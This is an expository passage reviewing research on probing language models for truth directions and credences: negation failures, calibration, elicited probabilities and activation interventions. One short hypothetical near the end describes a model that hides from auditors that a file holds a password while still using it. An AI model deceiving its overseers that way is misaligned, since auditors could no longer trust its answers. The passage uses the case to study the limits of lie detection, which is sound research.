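In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on 6,084 labeled sentences about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. Each probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they probed five layers of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so a probe that had learned only facts about the first five would fail the test.

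Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA-30B, a larger model with 60 layers, and got accuracies between 69 and 88 percent on the six topics. They then tested the probes on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", about half of which were true. The table gives the probes' accuracy for scientific facts.

| Layer | Original sentences | Negations, with none in training | Negations, after training on others |
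|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |

If a probe ignored the word "not", it would be right about a negation exactly when it was wrong about the original sentence, which is about 18 percent of the time. The probes' actual accuracy of 37 to 41 percent suggests that they responded mostly, but not only, to something like association. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, along with the original versions of the facts. The probes still did little better than guessing.

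Contrast-consistent search did no better. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each sentence with its negation and got accuracies of 50 to 57 percent, where 50 is the minimum. The probes achieved very low losses, usually by detecting the word "not". In the last layer, for example, their average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. Such outputs give a low loss because they are near 0 or 1 and add up to about 1, but they don't indicate whether a sentence is true. The method first subtracts each group's average activation, which should have hidden the difference in wording but evidently did not.

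Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better way of removing the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair might work. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even after researchers remove it, the next most prominent difference need not be truth.

### Properties that coincide with truth

Negated statements are easy to add to a training set, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more varied data will not completely solve the problem of probes failing to generalize. A probe is trained to predict labels, and in these datasets other properties of the statements, such as being widely believed or easy to verify online, fit the labels about as well as truth does.

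They compare this to training a classifier to distinguish cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier may learn to recognize grass instead of cows. The remedy is to include a photograph of a cow on sand. For a probe, the equivalent would be a sentence on which truth and popular belief differ, such as the denial of a common misconception. But no such sentence can separate truth from verifiability, because researchers can label only what they can verify.

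Errors in the labels can also favor probes that track something other than truth. One sentence in Azaria and Mitchell's data states that humans have five senses, a claim that is common in textbooks but not clearly true. If such sentences are labeled "true", a probe for what textbooks contain would score higher than a probe for truth.

Doing without labels does not avoid the problem, because a direction for popular belief would give consistent and confident readings on contrast pairs too.

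Researchers have ruled out some alternative explanations, including that the direction tracks how probable a sentence is as text, which is what a language model learns to predict. Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability in LLaMA-2-70B had a correlation of 0.85 for affirmative sentences about cities. For negated sentences the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives the highest probability to "France" among countries that could follow "The city of Paris is not in".

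Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did well where truth and probability were correlated and worse than chance where they diverged. The model's activations must therefore contain information about truth beyond the probability of the text. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot use their simple, uncontroversial sentences to distinguish truth from common belief or verifiability.

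### From two directions to one

Marks and Tegmark found that whether opposite statements share a truth direction depends on the model's size. They tested statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of each type separated along the same line but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on "larger" statements would label "smaller" statements backwards. In LLaMA-2-70B, the two types shared a direction. Training on both types also helped with unrelated subjects. In both models, probes trained only on these comparisons were over 95 percent accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

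Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negation by separating two directions. A general direction g distinguishes true from false sentences of every kind. A polarity-sensitive direction q points towards truth for affirmative sentences and towards falsehood for negated ones. We can write an activation, apart from whatever else it represents, as

h = t·g + t·n·q,

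where t is 1 for true and −1 for false, and n is 1 for affirmative and −1 for negated. The two-dimensional example follows this formula with g = (1, 0) and q = (0, 2). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences finds g + q, and one trained only on negated sentences finds g − q.

Bürger and colleagues found this structure in versions of LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA3-8B and Gemma-7B. They built a probe that estimates both directions, and it classified simple statements with 94 percent accuracy. They also tested it on a more realistic set of 52 scenarios in which the model itself produces a lie. Its accuracy was 95 percent, compared with 79 percent for a logistic probe and 73 percent for contrast-consistent search.

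A reader asked whether g might be a mixture of narrower features, such as one that reverses in French the way q reverses with "not". Bürger and colleagues replied that they could not rule this out, though g had worked on new topics and types of sentences. Negation had raised the same question about the earlier probes, and further tests can make such a mixture less likely but cannot exclude it.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences alone and tested them on negations in eight models. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four topics in the Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B models, on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures Levinstein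 and Herrmann found came from the model rather than the probes. They argue that in more capable models, the truth direction learned from affirmative sentences largely coincides with the general one.

The trend is informative, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a count of four topics could include some results barely better than chance. Their other tests are stronger. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained the same probes on its activations, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned.

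Probes trained on simple statements also transferred to sentences joined by "and" or "or", and to exam and trivia questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 55 percent of the trivia questions correctly. A probe classified 80 percent of the model's answers as true, and 64 percent of those were correct. The probe is a useful filter, but it accepts many wrong answers.

How well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones, as in the two-dimensional example. Probes from the middle layers handled negations well.

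Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 percent and the general one for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction dominated. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. This may also be why a probe can seem excellent on its training sentences and still measure association rather than truth.

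Levinstein and Herrmann probed only three late layers of LLaMA-30B, so the use of an early layer cannot explain their results. The age of the model or the quality of the sentences is a more likely cause.

### Cones and separate directions for falsehood

Other researchers doubt that a single direction is enough even in the later layers. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for several directions at right angles to each other, v₁ to vₖ, such that every mixture

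λ₁v₁ + … + λₖvₖ, with no λ below zero and not all of them zero,

affects the model's judgements of truth. The set of these mixtures is a cone.

The researchers asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple factual statements and trained the directions on three losses. The first two favor directions that make the model answer "Yes" when added to the activations for a false statement and "No" when removed from the activations for a true one. The third penalizes changes in how the model responds to unrelated instructions. To test a cone, they drew 64 random mixtures of its directions and counted how often removing one turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

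In Qwen-2.5-7B, this happened every time for cones of one to five dimensions, and in Gemma-2-9B the rate was 97 percent at five. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, it fell from 100 percent at two dimensions to 54 percent at three and 27 percent at five. Larger models seem to have room for more such directions. But the training selected directions for their effect on the words "Yes" and "No", so a direction that represented agreement, or a readiness to say "Yes", would have passed the same test. The five dimensions therefore need not all concern truth.

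Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. If truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of −1. The similarity was higher for every type of probe, and furthest from −1 for the type that generalized best. A low reading for "true" may therefore not mean a high reading for "false". A claim about an invented town, for example, could be low on both. A single probe would give that claim a reading near the middle, and it might do the same for a claim to which the model assigns a probability of about 50%.

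The number of dimensions may not be fixed for a given model. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, argues that in small models the number depends on the model's knowledge.

### Why training produces a truth direction

Training text doesn't label which sentences are true, so it is not obvious why a language model should form a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that it forms because false statements tend to occur together. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than others to add that the earth is flat. A model that represents the first statement as false can therefore predict the second one better.

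As evidence, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event took place. The annotators labeled 2.09 percent of event mentions as certainly not having happened. If these labels were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both have this label 0.044 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09 percent. This is weak support, because the label also fits an event that an article correctly reports as cancelled.

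Their experiments with small models are more convincing. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, like "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In a proportion ρ of the sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that works out from the first attribute which type of sequence it is in can save up to

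H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the last token. The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are correct and only 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

The truth direction appeared even when 99 percent of the training sequences were correct. The model memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could separate correct sequences from random ones only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability when the first attribute in the sequence was wrong. The direction did not appear in these models when every training sequence was correct.

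Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a simplified version of the model computes the direction. The model stores each subject with its usual attribute. If the attribute in the text matches the stored one, their contributions partly cancel, which leaves a shorter vector than a mismatch does. A normalization step then scales all vectors to the same length, so what remains after a match becomes relatively larger. This makes the model's next prediction more confident and lets a linear probe tell matches from mismatches.

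Small transformers trained on ordinary factual sentences went through the same two phases. Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, assigned the correct answer a probability about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could form, and real models may well use others.

In these experiments, a "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject in the training data. If most texts repeated the same mistake, this mechanism would classify the mistake as true. This is a reason to expect a direction that tracks agreement with what people usually write, which is one of the alternatives to truth that Levinstein and Herrmann warned about. For moral claims, the equivalent direction would track the moral opinions people usually express.

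### Recall and calculation

The sentences in most of these experiments require the model only to recall a fact. Poulis and colleagues tested what happens when it has to work something out. They used four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and wrote statements that need more and more steps:

- recall: "The city of Paris is in France", its negation, and two such facts joined by "and";
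- counting: "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund";
- arithmetic with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48.

At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple statements about cities worked well on negations and on pairs of facts. They also worked when the model had to count over a list of two cities, probably because the model could check each fact separately. Their performance began to decline with lists of three and became much worse with longer lists, although the facts were of the same kind. A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on lists of that length, so the activations contained some information about the right answer, but not along the direction that worked for shorter lists.

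The pattern for arithmetic was similar. Probes trained on examples with one operation did well on new examples of the same kind, worse on examples with two operations and worse still on those with three. Even probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

A probe may do poorly because the model represents its verdict differently, or because the model has not reached a verdict. A probe trained on lists of five succeeds on them, which suggests the first explanation. For arithmetic with three operations, the model may not have finished the calculation by the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, which would have helped to distinguish these cases. Their harder statements were also longer, and length alone could affect a probe.

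Instructions also affect truth directions. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles, and some probes trained on bare statements did badly when the question was added. But the question also made the directions for different tasks more alike. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 on those facts with it or a similar instruction. A model may evaluate a statement more fully when its answer depends on doing so, and may often leave the evaluation of a bare statement incomplete. Other text before a statement also affects the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, found that the directions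 with and without added context are roughly at right angles in early layers and converge in the middle ones.

More varied training data should help with some of these failures. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Junteng Liu and colleagues, who found that probes trained on one task transferred poorly, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. It is unclear how far the results apply to larger models or to models that write out their reasoning. If a model has already written "Munich and Dortmund are in Germany, so there are two", it can use that text to judge the statement about the five cities.

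Many moral judgements resemble the counting task more than the recall task because they require the model to combine several considerations. Whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence, for example, depends on who is at risk, how serious the danger is and what the patient was promised. A direction that works perfectly for statements about capitals and chemical elements could fail on such a case, even if the model represents each consideration accurately.

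## Whether a probe's score measures a degree of belief

Even a direction that separated true statements from false ones on every subject would only sort them into two groups, whereas a credence is a matter of degree. A probe's output is a number between 0 and 1, as a credence is, but whether it is the model's own degree of belief depends on how the probe came to produce it.

### Why the probe's probability is not the model's

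Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the loss on a probe's probabilities is used to train the probe but not the language model, whose weights stay fixed. The probe learns to map the model's activations to probabilities that minimize this loss. Even if the model has credences and the probe has located them, the probe's probabilities may differ from those credences.

Contrast-consistent search trains a probe with a confidence loss that rewards extreme outputs. If the model has a credence of 0.6 in a statement, a probe that accurately outputs 0.6 for the statement and 0.4 for its negation can lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01. If the probe's constant is zero, multiplying its coefficients by about 11 produces this change without any further information about the model. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that such a probe could at best show which statements a model believes, not how strongly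 it believes them.

A logistic probe trained on labels has no confidence loss, but its outputs also move toward 0 and 1 during training if the data are separable, meaning that some direction has every true statement on one side and every false one on the other. Suppose the totals that the probe feeds into the logistic function are 1 and 2 for two true statements and −1 and −2 for two false ones. The table shows how multiplying the coefficients changes both the average penalty and the reading for a new statement whose original total was 0.2.

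| Coefficients multiplied by | Average penalty in training | Reading for the new statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.88 |

The penalty keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so the reading for the new statement depends on when the researchers stop training or how strongly they discourage large coefficients. Data are often separable because each activation contains so many numbers. With 4,000 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 statements, even if the researchers label the statements at random.

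When the data are not separable, the penalty has a minimum, but it need not be at the model's credence. Suppose that 100 statements produce activations the probe can't tell apart, that the model has a credence of 0.6 in each, and that 90 of them are true. A probe that outputs 0.6 for all of them has an average penalty of 0.55, while one that outputs 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.33. Training therefore corrects for the model's underconfidence, so the probe's score doesn't reveal it. The probe estimates how often statements that produce these activations are true, which is useful to know but is not the model's credence.

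### What a scale of belief requires

A probe's readings are credences only if they rank statements by the model's confidence in them. The readings for a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and so must the readings for any set of outcomes of which exactly one will happen. Evidence must change the readings by a sensible amount, and the model's choices must depend on both the readings and what is at stake.

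A scale can meet some of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose a model has credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 that Ana, Ben and Carla will win an election in which nobody else is standing. A probe has found these credences, but training has tripled their log-odds. (The log-odds of p are log(p / (1 − p)), the total that the logistic function converts back into p.)

| Statement | Model's credence | Probe's reading |
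|---|---|---|
| Ana will win | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ben will win | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Carla will win | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The readings are in the right order. Readings for complementary statements also add up to 1, such as 0.07 for "Ben will win" and 0.93 for "Ben will not win". A researcher who checked only these two conditions would accept the scale, even though the readings for all the possible winners add up to 0.59 instead of 1.

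The same distortion would turn the credence of 0.25 in rain held by the woman with the umbrella into a reading of 0.04. Dark clouds, which she thinks are four times as common on rainy days as on dry ones, should raise her credence to 0.57, but the reading would rise to 0.70, as if she thought they were 64 times as common. If a soaking has a disutility of 5 and taking the umbrella has a disutility of 1, a credence of 0.04 gives an expected disutility of 0.18 for leaving the umbrella behind, so we would wrongly predict that she leaves it.

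A system makes avoidable errors if the probabilities it assigns to a claim and its negation do not sum to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, give the example of a system that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. If it bought bets at these prices, it would pay 1.30 for two tickets of which exactly one pays 1. Losing money may not matter to a language model, but the philosopher James Joyce published an argument in 1998 that rests on accuracy instead. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, apply this argument to language models. They measure error by the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between the credences and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If the claim is true, 0.7 and 0.6 score 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45. If it is false, they score 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would score about 0.41 and 0.61,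 which is less error in both cases. Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the probability axioms, some coherent credences are more accurate whatever the facts are.

### Why calibration is not enough

Researchers often calibrate a probe by adjusting its outputs so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. This removes the worst effects of separable data, but the calibrated output can still differ from the model's credence. In the example of the 100 statements, the output is 0.9 and the credence is 0.6. They differ because calibration fits the probe to how often the statements are true, and a model, like a person, can have credences that are overconfident or underconfident.

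Calibration also concerns averages over many cases, so it does not guarantee that the probabilities given in any one case are consistent. For example, two weather forecasters could both be perfectly calibrated even if one looks only at the sky and the other only at a barometer. On a particular day, the first might give rain a probability of 0.7 while the second gives dry weather 0.6. A system that used the sky to judge whether it will rain and the barometer to judge whether it will stay dry would be calibrated on both questions, but its probabilities for that day would add up to 1.3 instead of 1. A probe could behave like this if adding "not" to a sentence changed which information the probe picked up.

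A commercial model called Jev suggests that the problem is real. Its developer, TypeSafe, trains it to answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with calibrated probabilities instead of text. Li and colleagues gave it 160 items, each with exactly one of three labels, such as whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked separately about each label and its negation. The probabilities for a label and its negation should sum to 1, but they were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. The probabilities for the three labels, which should also sum to 1, added up to 1.14.

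### Statements that are neither true nor false

A binary probe classifies statements as either true or false, so it is unclear what score it should give a statement the model knows nothing about, though we might hope for one near 0.5. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* tests this with statements about invented cities, drugs, diseases and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The researchers generated the names by imitating the letter patterns of real ones and checked that they did not exist, so no model could have learned whether the statements were true.

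They used conformal prediction to let three kinds of binary probe abstain. This method uses a separate set of labeled statements to find which scores are typical of true statements and which of false ones. For each new statement, the probe returns every label that fits its score. The method sets the score cut-offs so that the returned labels include the right one at least 90 percent of the time, provided that the new statements resemble the labeled ones. The probe abstains when it returns both labels or neither.

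The probes should have abstained on statements with invented names, but they often confidently labeled them true or false. In Llama-3-8B, a mean-difference probe scored most statements about invented cities as typical of true or false statements. It also confidently classified words such as "the" and "city" at the start of a sentence, before the sentence contained a claim, so its confidence there must come from something other than the model's confidence in a claim.

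A reading of 0.5 would not have been much more informative. The researchers point out that it could mean the model is unsure, or that the probe cannot extract what the model has computed. Many probes' raw scores are only distances from a dividing plane, and mapping them to the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function doesn't turn them into probabilities.

Their alternative probe sorts statements into three classes: true, false, and neither. It first learns which tokens in a statement carry the relevant signal, counting only those where the claim is complete, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". It then trains three classifiers, each of which separates one class from the other two, and a softmax function converts their scores into probabilities. This probe recognized the invented statements much better than the binary probes did, and it transferred better to new topics.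 It also outperformed a three-class probe trained only on the last token in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset.

The third class is an improvement, but it isn't a degree of belief. By the study's definition, a statement is "neither" when the model has too little support for both the statement and its negation. This would include a claim about Staakess, on which the model has no information, and the claim that a fair coin will land heads, even if the model has all the relevant information. Only the second clearly calls for a credence of 0.5. All the training examples for the third class contained made-up names, so the classifier may partly detect unfamiliar words.

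Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used this kind of probe to test whether the readings behave like probabilities. They calibrated probes for 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and took readings for pairs of statements and for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". They then checked whether the readings for x, P and the conditional could all come from a single probability distribution. This was exactly the case for at most 0.21 percent of pairs in any setting. But the readings were usually close. To make them coherent, each had to change by about 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for definitions. (These are medians across models of the root-mean-square change.)

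Adjustments this small are encouraging, but they may reflect the labels more than the model. The researchers labeled the conditionals by a logical rule, so the labels for x, P and "Given x, P" always fit together. A probe that predicted all of them perfectly would be perfectly coherent, even if the model had no degrees of belief. Dies and colleagues are careful to describe their readings as estimates of how far the model's representations support a statement, not as direct observations of a unique credence.

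### Graded states in numerical tasks

The clearest evidence that a language model has graded internal states comes from a task with no labels for true and false. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers, such as 533, 460, 689, 432, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched this distribution.

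The researchers then varied the mean from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation, or spread, from 20 to 200. The activations moved smoothly along one curve as the mean changed, and along another as the spread changed. A set of linear probes identified which of nine means a list had with 0.87 to 0.99 accuracy, depending on the layer. But each probe worked only locally. One trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 did worse the further the researchers moved it along the curve.

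The curve also matters for interventions. When the researchers moved an activation in a straight line from the typical position for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700, the model's predictions shifted upwards, but they were much too spread out by the time they centred on 500. When the researchers followed the curve instead, the spread stayed close to 100. If credences in ordinary statements also lie along a curve, equal steps along a single truth direction will not produce equal changes in confidence.

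The states also responded to evidence. In one test, the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean soon followed, while its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to the true value. The researchers compared this with an ideal observer who assumes that the distribution never changes. After 100 of the new numbers, that observer would still expect a mean of about 336. The model adapted much faster, which seems sensible, since real sequences change. When the researchers repeatedly switched the mean back and forth, the model adapted faster each time.

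Sarfati and colleagues call these states posteriors, meaning the beliefs about the mean and spread that the model forms after seeing the data. That term may be too strong, because a state that encodes a wide spread need not encode doubt about the mean. Someone who is certain that the mean is 500 and the spread is 100 will still be unsure what the next number is. But the states do come in degrees and change with the evidence. The finding also goes beyond Shai and colleagues' work on small networks, because this model was trained on ordinary text.

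The task also avoids a difficulty that arises almost everywhere else, which is that a token's probability is usually not the probability of a proposition. Here, a probability of 0.004 for the token "512" is a probability of 0.004 that the next number is 512. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that such continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language. Nobody has yet found a comparable curve for claims like "This drug causes headaches".

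### Asking the model for its confidence

Researchers who do not trust probes can ask the model how confident it is. A stated figure is a single random sample and may imitate how a well-calibrated person talks, but they can test whether a model's figures are consistent with one another. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Freedman and Toni that models could not report credences satisfying basic axioms of probability. The best current models do much better.

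Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X given z), summed over all possibilities z.

For example, a model might read a news source's report and the source's track record. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 that the source is careful, and a probability that the report is true of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. It should then give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another.

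The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the calculated ones by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. These were equivalent to about 7 to 9 points for probabilities near 50 percent. GLM 5.3 had the same average error as Gemini, but its errors, unlike Gemini's, mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of them.

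Potash also found that every model gave less accurate answers where its numbers were less consistent, so the test is a good way to spot unreliable answers without knowing the right ones. It is weaker evidence that models have credences, because a model can work out a coherent answer on request without having had any degree of belief in the claim beforehand. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and they were most consistent when the prompt supplied all the numbers and they only had to calculate.

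### Counting repeated answers

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Keeling and Street object that the counts depend on settings that have nothing to do with what the model believes, such as the temperature and the sampling method. Lowering the temperature makes the most common answer even more common. To see the effect of the sampling method, suppose a model asked who directed *Fight Club* would answer Fincher 40 percent of the time, Coppola 35 percent and Tarantino 25 percent, and treat each name as one token. Top-k sampling chooses only among the k most probable tokens, so if k is 1, the model will answer Fincher every time. Top-p sampling chooses from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds p. If p is 0.7, Tarantino is excluded and Fincher's share rises to 53 percent.

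Keeling and Street's remedy is to exclude no tokens and keep the temperature used in training. Even then, the frequencies need not match the model's credences. A person with a credence of 0.6 that Fincher directed the film may say yes every time we make them choose between yes and no. Likewise, a model could give the same answer in all of a hundred samples with any credence above one half in that answer.

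### Reading the next-token probabilities

Next-token probabilities avoid the need for repeated sampling. Hofweber and colleagues give the most developed defence of turning them into credences by comparing affirmative replies with negative ones. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and count whole replies, such as "I couldn't agree more", as well as single tokens. The model's credence in p is then

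cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent).

If the assenting replies have a total probability of 0.7, the dissenting ones 0.1 and everything else 0.2, the credence is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

Keeling and Street object to the omission of "probably" and "perhaps", but Hofweber and colleagues leave these words out on purpose. They hold that "I am quite sure that p" combines an assent to p with a comment on the speaker's own confidence. If we counted the comment when measuring the credence, we could no longer ask whether the two matched. This reason is sound, but the omission has strange results. Suppose a model replies "Probably" with a probability of 0.8, "Yes" with 0.05 and "No" with 0.05. The formula gives a credence of 0.5, although answers that lean towards yes have a total probability of 0.85.

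Hofweber and colleagues' definition allows credences to be incoherent. A model's credences in p and not-p come from two different questions, and if they don't add up to 1, the model is irrational but still has those credences. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as part of what makes a state belief-like. The difference matters in practice because violations of coherence can be large. Li and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B their questions about labels and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The sum of the results for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.293 on average. In 196 of 480 pairs, "no" was more probable than "yes" for both.

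Qwen's stated probabilities make it harder to call the model very irrational. When Li and colleagues asked it to write out its probabilities, the totals differed from 1 by only 0.122 and were slightly too high on average, whereas the first-token totals were much too low. The same model appears to have two sets of credences, depending on how we ask. At least one of the methods must be measuring something other than credence, such as a general tendency to answer "no".

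A more modest approach treats a model's answers as evidence of a credence without equating the two. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. Smolin found this a useful description of highly capable models, but this approach also starts from the model's outputs.

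Hofweber and colleagues say their account covers only "revealed belief" and does not work for a model that has learned to lie. Suppose a model is certain that a file contains a password but has learned to hide this from auditors. When an auditor asks whether the password is there, the model answers "No" with probability 0.95 and "Yes" with probability 0.05. The formula then assigns the model a credence of 0.05 that the file contains the password.

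## Whether the model acts on the state

A model that has learned to deny that a file contains a password may still open that file when it needs the password. An internal state then guides the model's actions even though the model conceals it in its answers. A probe might find such a state, but showing that it guides the model's actions requires an intervention.

### Why decodable information can be idle

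In the earlier two-dimensional example, the first number in each activation marked whether a sentence about Paris was true, and the second marked how closely the model associates Paris with the country named. Suppose the next layer computes the model's answer from the second number alone. A probe that reads the first number still classifies all four sentences correctly. But if researchers change the first number from 1 to −1 for "Paris is in France", the answer stays the same because no later step uses that number.

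Activations contain thousands of numbers, so they can carry a lot of information that the model does not use. Some of it is left over from earlier processing, and some is a by-product of information that the model does use.

To test for use, researchers first choose a direction v, usually from a probe or from the difference between two average activations. They then run the model on new text and change the activation h at certain tokens and layers. They can shift it,

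h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the size of the push, or they can swap in all or part of an activation saved from another text. They also work out which outputs should change if the state has the role they suspect, and which should not. Finally, they repeat the test with random directions of the same length, because a large push in any direction can disrupt a model. If the chosen direction changes 40 percent of the answers and random directions change 35 percent, the experiment has mostly measured damage.

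A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. The model may not use the information, or it may also store it at other tokens and layers, so that a single edit leaves enough copies to produce the same output.

### Changing verdicts and changing plans

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations of LLaMA-2 models along their truth directions, at the tokens where the models seem to summarize a statement. This made the models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

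In the same year Kenneth Li, lead author of the Othello study, and colleagues published a method called inference-time intervention. They used probes to find the attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted those outputs in the direction associated with true answers as the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the truthfulness of the Alpaca model rose from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

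These results show that the directions affect what models write, but they are weak evidence that the directions represent beliefs. Intervening on a direction for agreement, or for the word "TRUE", would also reverse verdicts. Li and colleagues changed whole answers, which is harder to explain this way. However, their direction could have made the model more cautious or less inclined to repeat popular sayings.

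A change in a plan would be stronger evidence. Suppose a model is planning a trip for a user who wants to visit a museum, and it schedules the visit for Tuesday because the museum is closed on Mondays. Researchers then push its activations for "The museum is closed on Mondays" towards falsehood. If the new plan includes Monday as a possible day for the visit but keeps the same hotel and budget, a direction for saying "TRUE" could not explain the change, because the plan contains no verdict. The effect should also depend on the user's goal. If the user wants to photograph the building without visitors, the model should choose Monday before the edit and no longer favour it afterwards.

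### Deciding whether to answer

Experiments published in 2026 examine models' decisions rather than their verdicts. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied when models decline to answer. They gave models 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of the chosen option, calibrated on separate questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain when that confidence was about 77 percent.

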